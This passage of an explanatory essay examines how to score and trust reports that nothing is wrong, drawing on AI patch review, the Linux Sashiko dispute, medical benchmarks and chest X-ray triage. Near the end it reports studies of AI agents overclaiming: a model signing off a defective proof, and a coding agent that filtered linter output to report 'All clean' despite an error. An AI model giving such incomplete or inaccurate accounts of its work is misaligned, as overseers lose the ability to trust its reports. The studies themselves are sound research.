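| Skip unpromising bugs and reject patches judged wrong | 33 | 29% |
| Skip unpromising bugs and keep the top quarter of patches by score | 25 | 35% |
| Skip unpromising bugs and keep the top tenth of patches by score | 12 | 53% |

Used alone, the strictest patch filter raised the success rate to 29%.

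"Abstain" here means not attempting a repair. Every bug in the experiment was real, so the system never had to decide whether anything was wrong. Skipped bugs still need repair, and a team that closed the bug reports because of the filter would miss real bugs.

The filters discarded a lot of good work. The agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of 20 attempts. Only about 17 of those 47 got past the first filter, which set aside the other 30 or so along with roughly 106 bugs that the agent never fixed. The patch filter also rejected successful repairs. Depending on how strict it was, it took 2, 4 or 7 percentage points off the share of attempts that both worked and reached a developer, a heavy loss when so few attempts worked to begin with.

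Cambronero and colleagues also tried a checker that read the repair agent's full record without first writing a description of a correct fix. It accepted 64% of the wrong patches, compared with 28% for the checker that had the description. The checkers saw different information, so the experiment can't isolate the reason, but the researchers suspect that a model shown a patch readily accepts that it works. The result supports giving the checker a standard separate from the repair agent's reasoning.

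Running a test can work better than asking the model for another opinion. In one study of 50 bugs found by automated tools, each bug already had a test that reproduced it. A developer who looked at four patches that passed this test would find at least one acceptable patch 74% of the time. Adding the model's judgment made the result worse.

### When it is right to over-report

Cloudflare sets its search agents to over-report. This can be sensible when a good filter follows, because the filter can remove false alarms but can't recover faults the agents didn't report.

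Consider again 1,000 files, of which 20 are faulty. The careful reviewer has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. An eager reviewer has 98% sensitivity but only 70% specificity. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the false alarms and wrongly removes 5% of the real faults. On average, the results would be:

| | Real faults reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 18.0 | 98.0 |
| Careful reviewer and filter | 17.1 | 9.8 |
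| Eager reviewer | 19.6 | 294.0 |
| Eager reviewer and filter | 18.6 | 29.4 |

Few teams would want the eager reviewer's 294 false alarms, but with a filter it finds more faults and raises fewer false alarms than the careful reviewer does without one. If both have filters, the eager reviewer finds about 1.5 more faults but raises about 20 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing a fault is more than about 13 times as bad as raising a false alarm. That may well be true of security flaws, but it isn't true of untidy code.

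The example assumes that the filter works equally well on both reviewers' findings. If the filter misreads code in the same way as the reviewer, it will pass many false alarms. A filter that removed real and false findings at the same rate would shorten the list without raising the share of real faults in it. Google's filters were much weaker than this one, so a team should measure its own filter before relaxing the search. It should check a sample of the rejected findings, because it can't tell from the findings that were kept how many real faults were lost.

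### The dispute over AI review in Linux

Without such a filter, people do the filtering themselves. Developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, argued about this through much of 2026. In March, Roman Gushchin and his colleagues introduced Sashiko, a system that uses a language model to review proposed changes, or patches, to the Linux kernel, the system's core. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that reviewing code, rather than writing it, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects.

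According to the documentation for Sashiko, the system found 53.6% of the bugs in a test based on 1,000 commits. Human reviewers had missed every bug in the test. The stated false alarm rate is "well within 20% range", but this estimate comes from limited manual checks, and most of the false alarms were debatable.

Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, announced that he would not apply patches until their authors had resolved or convincingly refuted every issue Sashiko raised. Morton (2026) argued that the first rule is not to add bugs, and that a hit rate of 50% would justify the time spent checking. He had counted 22 replies in which authors agreed their patches needed changes and 2 in which they said no changes were needed.

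Lorenzo Stoakes, another memory-management maintainer, objected that this count made Sashiko look too accurate. Stoakes (2026) included about 10 patches whose authors hadn't yet replied, which lowered the rate to 22 out of 35, or 63%. Morton had also counted a review as a success if at least one of its comments was right, while Stoakes estimated that only about half of the comments were valid. If every review contained three comments, each with an independent 50% chance of being valid, about 88% of reviews would contain at least one valid comment, even though half of all the comments would be wrong.

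Both men were therefore willing to argue from a figure of about 50%, but they disagreed about the burden of checking. At that rate, checking a comment is worthwhile if catching a bug is worth more than twice the effort of a check. Morton was thinking of the harm a kernel bug can do. Stoakes was concerned about a few overworked experts, who would have to decode complicated comments and might face new ones each time Sashiko ran. He also worried that newcomers would keep rewriting sound patches to satisfy mistaken comments. He wanted each area's maintainers to decide how to use Sashiko, and to consider only serious reports they could verify quickly.

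Stoakes (2026) wasn't against the tool, and had thanked Gushchin the previous week for several bugs that Sashiko found in Stoakes's own patches. In the same exchange, Gushchin said that a colleague's earlier review prompts had strongly discouraged false alarms and that reviews using them had missed real problems as a result, though he had no firm figures. He later asked Stoakes to imagine a system that found every bug with a 20% false-alarm rate, which Gushchin thought attractive. Stoakes replied that Sashiko was very far from that.

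Some comments are correct but irrelevant to what the author asked. *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) sorted 466 findings by subject and found that about 9% concerned problems that predated the patch. These were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they took up 28% of the review on average. An author who wants to know whether a patch is sound may have to deal with somebody else's bug. The analysis did not check whether the findings were correct.

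Readers of LWN, a Linux news site, disagreed about how much harm false alarms do. pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, noted that human reviewers also raise them, as questions. pm215 (2026) replied that answering a person's mistaken question at least teaches that person something, whereas a tool's false alarm is a pure loss. pm215 added that too many false alarms lead people to ignore real problems. Another reader feared that a convincing false alarm could lead a developer to add a bug to working code. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, answered that in their experience Sashiko was rarely wrong when it was definite, and that its uncertain comments were the weaker ones.

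Estimates of Sashiko's accuracy still differed widely in May. In the discussion that began with *Stop false review statements* (Kozlowski, 2026), Krzysztof Kozlowski estimated that roughly 80% to 90% of Sashiko's findings were false alarms, while Guenter Roeck said that 80% to 90% of those he had seen were right. Both were giving impressions rather than counts. They may have been reviewing different kinds of code, or disagreeing about whether a correct but trivial comment is a false alarm.

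Each group of maintainers could decide whether to use Sashiko. The developers of the ext4 file system first had it send reviews only to the maintainer and the patch's author. They found the false alarms tolerable and decided to send reviews to their whole mailing list. In July, after a dispute over Sashiko, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, defended AI as a useful tool (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*).

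The argument in May had started because Sashiko had begun replying with "Reviewed-by" when it found no problems in a patch. Kernel developers use this tag to state their opinion that a patch is suitable and has no serious problems left. Kozlowski objected that only a person can make that statement. Gushchin explained that maintainers needed some sign that the review had finished without findings. If Sashiko sent nothing, they had to check its website to tell a clean result from a review that was still running.

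Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suggested a plain line reporting that the tool found everything good, with a link to the review, and Gushchin agreed. Jonathan Corbet, who wrote the rules for "Reviewed-by", proposed "Scanned-by" if developers wanted a formal tag. This tag would record that the tool had examined the patch, without vouching for it.

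## Scoring null findings across a test set

The kernel developers who disagreed about Sashiko's false alarms were relying on impressions. Sashiko's published test could not have settled the argument, because it counts how many known bugs the system finds, and a reviewer that flagged every line of every patch would score very well. A fair test also needs cases known to be sound and a way for the model to report that nothing is wrong. Its results should appear next to the scores of two imaginary reviewers that ignore the cases, one always reporting that nothing is wrong and the other always reporting a fault.

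### Two reviewers who never look

Suppose a test contains 100 faulty programs and 100 sound ones, and a model has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity.

| | Faulty programs reported | Sound programs passed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "nothing wrong" | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| Always "fault" | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0.67 |
| The model | 95 | 60 | 77.5% | 0.81 |

F1 is a popular score that combines the share of real faults reported with the share of fault reports that are right. It doesn't count the sound programs that a reviewer correctly passes, so a reviewer who reports a fault in every program still gets 0.67. The model's 0.81 is much less impressive compared with 0.67.

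The two baselines have the same accuracy only because this set is evenly split. If 180 of the 200 programs were faulty, always reporting a fault would be 90% accurate and have an F1 of 0.95. Averaging sensitivity and specificity avoids this problem, since both baselines score 50% whatever the mix of sound and faulty programs. But the average doesn't show which error a model tends to make, so developers should publish sensitivity and specificity separately. They should also count how often the model answers "I cannot tell" on sound programs and on faulty ones.

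An even split also makes better use of a small test. At a realistic base rate of 2%, a set of 200 programs would contain only four faulty programs, and a single miss would change the measured sensitivity by 25 percentage points. A team can measure both rates on an evenly split set and calculate how often the verdicts would be right at its own base rate, as in the earlier example of 1,000 files.

### When "no effect" is a winning strategy

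Medical examiners discovered that test-takers could game the script concordance test by always choosing the null answer. An answer earns full credit if it was the expert panel's most common choice, and partial credit if fewer experts chose it. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) used the results of three such tests to calculate what someone would have scored by answering 0 ("no effect") to every question. They also simulated random guessing on the test's usual five-point scale and on a three-point scale.

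| Test | Average of real examinees | Always "no effect" | Random guessing, five options | Random guessing, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 | 43.7 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 | 50.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 | 53.8 |

Always answering "no effect" scored 9 to 17 points higher than random guessing on the five-option scale. It scored lower than guessing only in surgery, on the three-option scale. In radiation oncology it matched the 70 medical students, who averaged 51.6. The students scored far above random guessing, so they did know something, but they earned no more credit than someone who answered "no effect" every time without reading the questions. Examiners often set the pass mark two standard deviations below the average, and by that rule the strategy would have passed in radiation oncology and neurology.

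The strategy of choosing 0, or "no effect", works because it was the panel's most common answer on 24% to 29% of the questions. It also earns partial credit on many of the others, where a few experts chose it because it is the middle of the scale. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real examinees use the strategy. Their examinees chose 0 for 22% to 28% of their answers, about as often as the experts did.

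The researchers then tried to repair the radiation oncology test. It had 22 questions to which the panel's most common answer was "no effect", and they removed these one at a time, recalculating the scores after each. When only 6 were left, the always-null score had fallen to 34.4, just low enough to fail. Their measure of the test's reliability hardly changed, even after they had removed all 22.

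But those were the questions that tested whether an examinee can recognise an irrelevant fact. Lubarsky and colleagues call this one of the test's unique properties and warn that removing the questions could make the test less valid. The shorter test would also penalise the opposite strategy less, because an examinee who treats every fact as significant would have fewer chances to be wrong. The language models that treated about 90% of red herrings as significant would have lost far fewer points on it.

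A better remedy is to keep the questions and report two scores, one for the 22 questions where "no effect" is the best answer and one for the rest. Someone who always answers "no effect" would get full marks on the first set but only 27.7 on the second, where real examinees average 47.7. Someone who never answers "no effect" would score very low on the first set and high on the second.

### Adding "none of the other answers"

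Most multiple-choice tests include the right answer in every question, so a model never has to reject all the options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced each right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

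All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. The other three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have done equally well on both forms, so the drop suggests that the models rely on familiar patterns. That seems too strong. In the original form, a model only has to find the best listed answer, which it can do by eliminating the worst ones. To choose "None of the other answers", it has to be confident that every other option is wrong, which is harder for people too. The two models whose scores dropped least were the two trained to reason, which fits the researchers' explanation, though with 68 questions the margins of error are wide.

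"None of the other answers" also differs from a null finding because it is a claim about the list, not the patient. In the example that Bedi and colleagues print, the right answer had been "Reassurance". The altered list left out that option, and the model had to notice that it was missing.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger version with 17 models and three sets of medical questions. The hardest set came from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which publishes difficult real cases and asks readers what they would do next. The researchers removed the right answer, left up to three wrong ones (four in MedQA), and added one of three options: "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

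On the difficult cases, with three wrong answers listed, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. Random guessing would have chosen it 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in only 25% of cases and "I need assistance" in 20%. In the remaining cases, it picked a wrong treatment or test.

Guo and colleagues call all three choices abstention, since each avoids a wrong answer. But "None of the above" means that every option is wrong, while "I don't know" gives no judgment about them. If "I don't know" were the only abstention choice, a model that had ruled out all three options could not accurately report that. This might explain some of the drop, but it would not excuse choosing a wrong option.

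In another experiment, the models were told to pick "None of the above" if they could rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they weren't certain. On average, they picked "I don't know" in 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the question set, and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 picked "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Offering "I don't know" had no consistent effect on the number of wrong answers. With step-by-step reasoning, for example, GPT-5.2 gave 7% more wrong answers on MedQA but 6% fewer on the difficult cases.

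The researchers summarise their results as a "humility deficit", which is a model's accuracy when the right answer is listed minus its abstention rate when it isn't. They report that the deficit generally grows with model size, but a larger model can have a larger deficit even when it is better at rejecting bad lists. Suppose a small model finds 40% of the right answers and rejects 20% of the bad lists, while a large one finds 90% and rejects 50%. The large model is better at both tasks, but its deficit is 40 points and the small model's is 20. The researchers also write in their discussion that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models, although in their results GPT-4o abstained less on the difficult cases.

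Neither experiment offers "none" when the right answer is on the list, so a model that always chose it would get a perfect score on the altered questions and lose nothing elsewhere. None of the models came close, so the finding that they rejected too few lists still stands. But if a newer model scored 95%, nobody could tell whether it was better at spotting bad lists or just more likely to choose "none". To fix this, the examiner can replace one of the wrong answers in the original form of each question with "None of the other answers". Both forms then have the same number of options, and a model that always picks "none" gets exactly half of the questions right.

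### Counting pairs instead of cases

The two forms of such a question are a matched pair. If the model gets credit only when it answers both correctly, as suggested earlier for training, both baselines score zero.

On 100 pairs of faulty and repaired programs, the earlier model with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity passes only 60 of the repaired versions, so it can get at most 60 pairs right. It also misses 5 faults. If all five belong to pairs whose repaired version it passed, the total falls to 55. If its mistakes on the two halves are independent, the expected total is 100 × 0.95 × 0.60, or 57 pairs. The pair score is much lower than the model's accuracy on individual programs (77.5%) or its F1 (0.81), although all three are calculated from the same verdicts.

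The pairs it gets wrong are informative too. With independent mistakes, they divide up as follows:

- In 38 pairs, it reports a fault in both versions.
- In 3 pairs, it passes both versions.
- In 2 pairs, it passes the faulty version and reports a fault in the repaired one.

A developer can see from the first two numbers that this model raises too many false alarms. A model too reluctant to report faults might have the same pair score with those two numbers swapped. Different ways of guessing also get different pair scores. Flipping a fair coin gets a quarter of the pairs right, but guessing "fault" 90% of the time gets only 9%, though neither method can tell the versions apart.

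If the model gives probabilities, the test can also measure how often it gives the flawed function a higher probability of a flaw than the repaired version. *PatchCon* points out that the usual scores don't show this. A model that ranks most pairs correctly but reports a fault in both versions needs a higher threshold, while no threshold will help a model that ranks only half of the pairs correctly.

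The test also needs a rule for pairs in which the model doesn't give a verdict. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) scores unreadable answers both by leaving them out and by counting the whole pair as wrong. Both scores are also useful when the model answers "I cannot tell". A model that judges only 20 of 100 pairs and gets 18 right scores 90% if the other 80 are left out and 18% if they are counted as wrong.

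### Pairs of security flaws

Security researchers have used this method for several years. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, the collection of security flaws mentioned earlier, part of which pairs flawed functions with their repaired versions. The paper also proposed another strict score, the share of flaws a detector misses when its false alarm rate is no more than 0.5%. A detector can't improve that score by flagging more code indiscriminately.

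*Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) adopts PrimeVul's rule that both verdicts in a pair must be right, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses 187 PrimeVul pairs from 60 projects to study how models respond to reports from other security software. The repairs in PrimeVul have been public for years, so a recent model may have seen some of them in training.

The choice of score can affect a result more than the choice of model. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) tested seven models on six sets of pairs. On each set, the best and worst models differed by 0.07 to 0.18 in the share of pairs they got right. Scoring the same verdicts by F1 raised the result by 0.29 to 0.59, with a median of 0.44 across the 42 combinations of model and test set. Since F1 can't be higher than 1, at least half of those combinations must have had a pair score of 0.56 or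 less. A reader who compared one paper's F1 with another's pair score could mistake the difference in scoring for progress.

*TREAT* (2025) reports a far higher figure. GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of PrimeVul's pairs right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a flaw in both versions of 72.4% of them. GPT-4.1's result is hard to reconcile with the same study's test on single functions, where no model was more than 69.5% accurate. A model that judges each function separately has to be right about at least 90.8% of them to get 90.8% of pairs right. One possible explanation is that the models saw both versions together. That would be easier, because a model that knows one version is flawed only has to choose between them and never has to decide that nothing is wrong. A test of null findings should show the model each function separately, without revealing that it belongs to a pair.

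Pairs are also useful outside security, as in the planning tasks described earlier. But they are deliberately hard cases, so a pair score doesn't predict how often a model will be right in ordinary work. To estimate that, the test also needs a sample of ordinary cases.

### Clearing chest X-rays without a radiologist

In radiology, companies already sell software just to give null findings. Oxipit's ChestLink removes chest X-rays from the radiologist's list when it rates them as normal with high confidence, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. A mistaken null finding could leave a tumour untreated, but software that rarely gives null findings saves radiologists little time.

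*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers in Denmark tested a commercial system on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. Specialists judged 429 of the films completely normal, and the system cleared 120 of these (28%), which was only 7.8% of all the films. It also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal films, for a sensitivity of 99.1%. Only one of those ten was critical, and it showed a subtle pneumonia that the hospital's own report had also missed, according to the Radiological Society of North America's news item *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*.

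The hospitals' reports had a sensitivity of only 72.3%, but the software's higher sensitivity doesn't by itself show that it was better than the radiologists. It did not clear 309 of the 429 normal films, and a system that never cleared anything would have had a sensitivity of 100%. To compare two readers fairly, researchers have to hold one kind of error equal and then compare the other, or compare how serious the errors are.

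The same group did this with 1,961 patients in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). Here, films with only harmless findings counted as problem-free, giving 730 problem-free films and 1,231 others. The researchers first tried three settings of the software.

| Sensitivity | Abnormal films cleared by mistake | Problem-free films cleared |
|---|---|---|
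| 99.9% | about 1 | 179 (24.5%) |
| 99.0% | about 12 | 344 (47.1%) |
| 98.0% | about 25 | 385 (52.7%) |

Moving from the first setting to the second clears about 15 more problem-free films for each additional miss. Moving from the second to the third clears only about 3 more for each additional miss, a tradeoff few hospitals would accept.

The researchers then set the software to the same sensitivity as the hospitals' reports, 87.2%, so that both missed the same number of films. A radiologist graded the misses without knowing who had made them. The software missed a critical finding in 2.2% of the abnormal films, and the reports did so in 1.1%. More of the reports' misses were unimportant. Louis Plesner, who led the study, suggests in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) that radiologists, unlike the software, interpret a film in light of the patient's situation.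 Equal sensitivity therefore isn't enough for software that works alone. The software's critical misses were no more common than the reports' once its sensitivity was at least 95.4%.

Software that writes whole reports has also come close to radiologists without matching them. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of draft reports on chest X-rays. Raters judged that 18.5% of the AI's reports missed something, compared with 17.8% of the radiologists'. The review gives false-alarm rates of 11.3% for the AI and 9.7% for the radiologists, though the count it prints beside the 11.3% doesn't match that percentage.

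### A miss rate depends on what it is a share of

The largest recent trial in Britain ran for 12 months at five hospital sites. It was a silent trial, meaning the software classified every film but nobody acted on the results. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software classified 12,422 of 63,083 films as normal, about 20%. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%.

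The radiologists' reports disagreed with the software on roughly 750 of the films it had called normal. In 412 of these cases, the program that extracted verdicts from the written reports had made a mistake. Experts reviewed the rest and found 31 misses that mattered clinically. Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, but they divide by all 63,083 films, including the 50,661 that the software never cleared. Among the 12,422 films it did clear, the miss rate is 0.25%. The 0.05% figure would fall if the software cleared fewer films, so 0.25% is a better guide for a patient who receives a normal result.

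Neither figure counts abnormalities that the software and the radiologist both missed, because experts reviewed only the disagreements. Radiologists' reports do miss abnormalities. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 films with radiologists' reports and found 5,289 discrepancies. A radiologist checked them all and found 47 important findings that the reports had missed. The other 99% were false alarms or unimportant differences, but the review took less than five hours because most were obvious at a glance.

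*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies in which the share of films cleared ranged from 15% to 99.8%. The highest figure comes from a study of about a million films in India, only 0.3% of which were abnormal.

| | Denmark | India |
|---|---|---|
| Films with an abnormality | 72% | 0.3% |
| Share of those that the software reported | 99.1% | 66.7% |
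| Null findings that were right | 92.3% | 99.9% |
| Reduction in the odds of an abnormality after a null finding | about 31-fold | about 3-fold |

The software in the Indian study looks better if we compare only how often the null findings were right, but it missed a third of the abnormal films. So few films in that study were abnormal that calling every one normal, without looking at any, would have been right 99.7% of the time. The Danish result is also better than its 92.3% suggests, because the study counted even harmless findings as abnormalities.

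Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use, which is more than their evidence supports, since only two of the 11 studies followed patients forward in time. The best results come from a Russian study, apparently also led by Vasilev, for which the review lists no false alarms among 315,201 normal films. Most of the other studies found that high sensitivity came with many false alarms. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* found that software could exclude half of the normal films from Dutch hospitals at an acceptable threshold, which might save radiologists 15% of their work on chest X-rays.

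### Approvals and audits

Oxipit's ChestLink was the first system for autonomous analysis of chest X-rays to receive a European Class IIb certificate, according to Sectra (2026), the Swedish company that agreed to buy Oxipit in March. In September, Vara received European certification for software that reports normal breast screens without a radiologist directly reviewing them. That certificate covers 32 countries, according to Blake's *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (2026).

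Certification doesn't settle whether a hospital may use the software in this way. British rules require a human to sign off every report, so autonomous reporting was still illegal there in April (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*). In June, the US Food and Drug Administration gave a "breakthrough" designation to an Aidoc system that would draft preliminary reports on chest X-rays, but the designation doesn't permit reporting without a radiologist. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes the system as still in development.

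Nash and colleagues also point out that there is no agreed definition of "normal". One study might count an old scar as normal and another might count it as abnormal, and the choice affects how many films the software can clear and how many mistakes it seems to make. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal, so the software's null finding should refer only to the film and leave decisions about further tests to a doctor.

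Nash and colleagues worry that if normal films are removed, radiologists who see only difficult and abnormal ones will lose their sense of what normal looks like, much as students who practised on mostly abnormal films called too many healthy chests diseased. They suggest mixing some normal films back in.

Those films could also be used to check the software. Once no radiologist reads the cleared films, nobody will notice a missed tumour until the patient becomes ill, so Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random selection of them. The selection has to be large, because if 0.25% of cleared films contain a miss that matters, as in the British trial, a check of 200 films has about a 61% chance of finding none of them. With 1,000 films, the chance is still about 8%.

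## Judging a single report that nothing is wrong

A hospital can measure how often its software is wrong by auditing a thousand cleared X-rays, but most people who ask a model to review a program have only one report. They need to know how likely the model was to find a fault if there was one, and they can't learn that from the words "no problems found".

Readers of clinical trials often don't ask whether a trial could have detected a difference between treatments. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference, because many trials are too small to detect one. In their example, a trial compared the drug octreotide with vein-closing injections in patients bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. Even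 if one treatment was better by the amount they considered worthwhile, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data allowed for a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

By the usual standard, a trial of two identical treatments also has about a 5% chance of a significant result. So this trial was about as likely to miss significance whether or not the difference existed, and its negative result alone gave doctors no reason to change their minds. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five had a significant result, yet the combined data showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

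The title of their article is too strong if taken literally. If a search would nearly always have found a fault, its failure to find one is good evidence that there isn't one. The title's warning applies to searches that would probably have found nothing even if there were a fault.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was stricter about software. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) wrote that people can use testing to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence!" He was considering a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers, for which trying all 2^54 possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on the remark, points out that testing can prove a function correct if it covers every possible input. For example, a date function tested successfully on every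 date within 10,000 years of today is proved correct for those dates. Testing every input is impossible for most programs, so Dijkstra proposed studying how the program works as well as what it does.

### Updating on a null report

A null report is useful if it lowers the probability of a fault enough, even if it doesn't prove there is none. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 programs like this one are faulty, so the chance of a fault before the review is 10%. Suppose also, for now, that the reviewer never raises a false alarm.

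A search that catches 80% of faults finds 80 of the 100 faulty programs and misses 20. It gives null reports on those 20 and on the 900 sound programs, so 20 of its 920 null reports are wrong, or about 2.2%. A search that catches 20% of faults misses 80, so 80 of its 980 null reports are wrong, or about 8.2%. If the team's action threshold is 5%, it can stop after a null report from the better search but not after one from the worse search, even if the two reports are identical.

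In general, if p is the probability of a fault beforehand and s is the sensitivity of the search, the probability after a null report is:

p × (1 − s) / (1 − p × s)

False alarms change this only slightly when the search is good. If the search that catches 80% of faulty programs also flagged 10% of sound ones, the chance of a fault after a null report would be 2.4% instead of 2.2%. But a search that flags 20% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones is no better than guessing, so its null report leaves the chance of a fault at 10%.

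Null reports on each part of a program also don't justify a null report on the whole. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the probability that all of them are correct is roughly p to the power N. If 100 files each have a 2.2% chance of containing a fault after a review, and the faults are independent, the chance that the whole program has no faults is only about 11%.

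### How much was examined

A reviewer is unlikely to find a fault in a file they haven't opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often AI agents reported defects they had or hadn't seen in full. They built five collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a billing service and a set of mathematical proofs, and planted between one and four defects in each. Twelve models reviewed the collections, and the researchers used records of the agents' actions to determine which lines each agent had seen. When an agent had seen every line needed to identify a defect, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it hadn't.

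The table applies these two rates to a program with a 10% chance of a fault, assuming that any fault is equally likely to be anywhere in the program and that the reviewer raises no false alarms.

| Share of the program read | Sensitivity | Chance of a fault after a null report |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 43% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 18% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.1% |

Cloudflare estimates that a single agent session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a large repository, so a null report from one session would leave the chance at almost exactly 10%. A reviewer who knows which parts are risky and reads those first will do better than the table suggests, which is a good reason to ask which parts the reviewer read, as well as how many.

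A model can read everything and still miss a defect. Smyth and colleagues also gave a model a single file with a defective proof and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it did, it corrected the faulty step while restating it, by adding a condition that the file lacked, and then found nothing wrong with the argument. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that didn't. The researchers suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was on the page. This mistake is easier to catch when a report quotes the important lines exactly.

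### Planted faults and the rule of three

The calculation requires the search's sensitivity, which a reader can rarely look up. A team can estimate it by inserting known faults into copies of the program, running the same search on the copies, and counting how many of the faults it finds.

Suppose the search finds all 60 planted faults. Its miss rate may still be above zero, because a search that misses 1 fault in 50 has about a 30% chance of finding all 60. If the miss rate is m, the probability of no misses among n faults is (1 − m)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with the result, which is 4.9% for 60 faults.

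The shortcut, now known as the rule of three, is to divide 3 by n, which here gives 5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote about this kind of problem in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without a death or complication. The full formula is better for smaller series.

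| Planted faults, all found | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

So a few planted faults can show that a search is very poor, but not that it is good. The rule also applies only if there are no misses. A single miss among the 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%.

The 5% figure is a pessimistic limit, not a best estimate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that people who use such limits in later calculations to be cautious may make worse decisions. With a miss rate of 5%, a null report would lower a 10% chance of a fault to 0.55%. But if every miss rate seemed equally likely before the test, the average estimate after 60 successes would be 1 in 62, or 1.6%, and the same report would lower the chance of a fault to 0.18%. A team that orders a second review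 when the chance of a fault exceeds 0.3% would order one if it used the pessimistic limit, but not if it used the average. Another common neutral starting assumption gives a miss rate of only 0.8%. The researchers therefore recommend using any real information available, which here might include how often similar reviewers have missed faults.

All of this assumes that the planted faults resemble real ones. Suppose a team plants only one-line slips, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and the search finds them all. If half the real faults are inconsistencies between two parts of the program, and the search misses 60% of those, its real miss rate is at least 30%.

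Smyth and colleagues validated each defect before using it. A model given only the relevant files had to report the defect, and had to stop reporting it once the researchers removed the defect. If the evidence was spread over several files, the model also had to not report the defect when any of those files was missing. These checks establish that a defect is real and possible to find, but they don't show that it is typical of the mistakes programmers make. Researchers can get more typical defects by undoing old repairs in the project's history, though a model may have seen a repair in training if it was public.

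It is also better to spread planted faults over many copies of the program. A reviewer who keeps finding faults in one copy may start to expect more and search harder than usual, much as people find a nodule on an X-ray more easily when they know one is likely.

### What a null report should include

A reader can estimate the sensitivity of a search only if the reviewer describes it. A good null report therefore includes:

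- the question, meaning which fault the reviewer looked for and in which version of the program
- what the reviewer examined and what they left out
- the checks they ran, with the output
- what those checks would have detected if it had been there
- how much doubt remains
- what should reopen the case.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar contents for any report of finished work. In one of its cases, an agent ran a linter, a tool that checks code for errors and poor style, but displayed only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". It saw that the linter had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and it reported "All clean." But the linter can print the same summary when it has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error. If the agent had included that line of output in its report,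 a reader could have noticed that it didn't support the claim.

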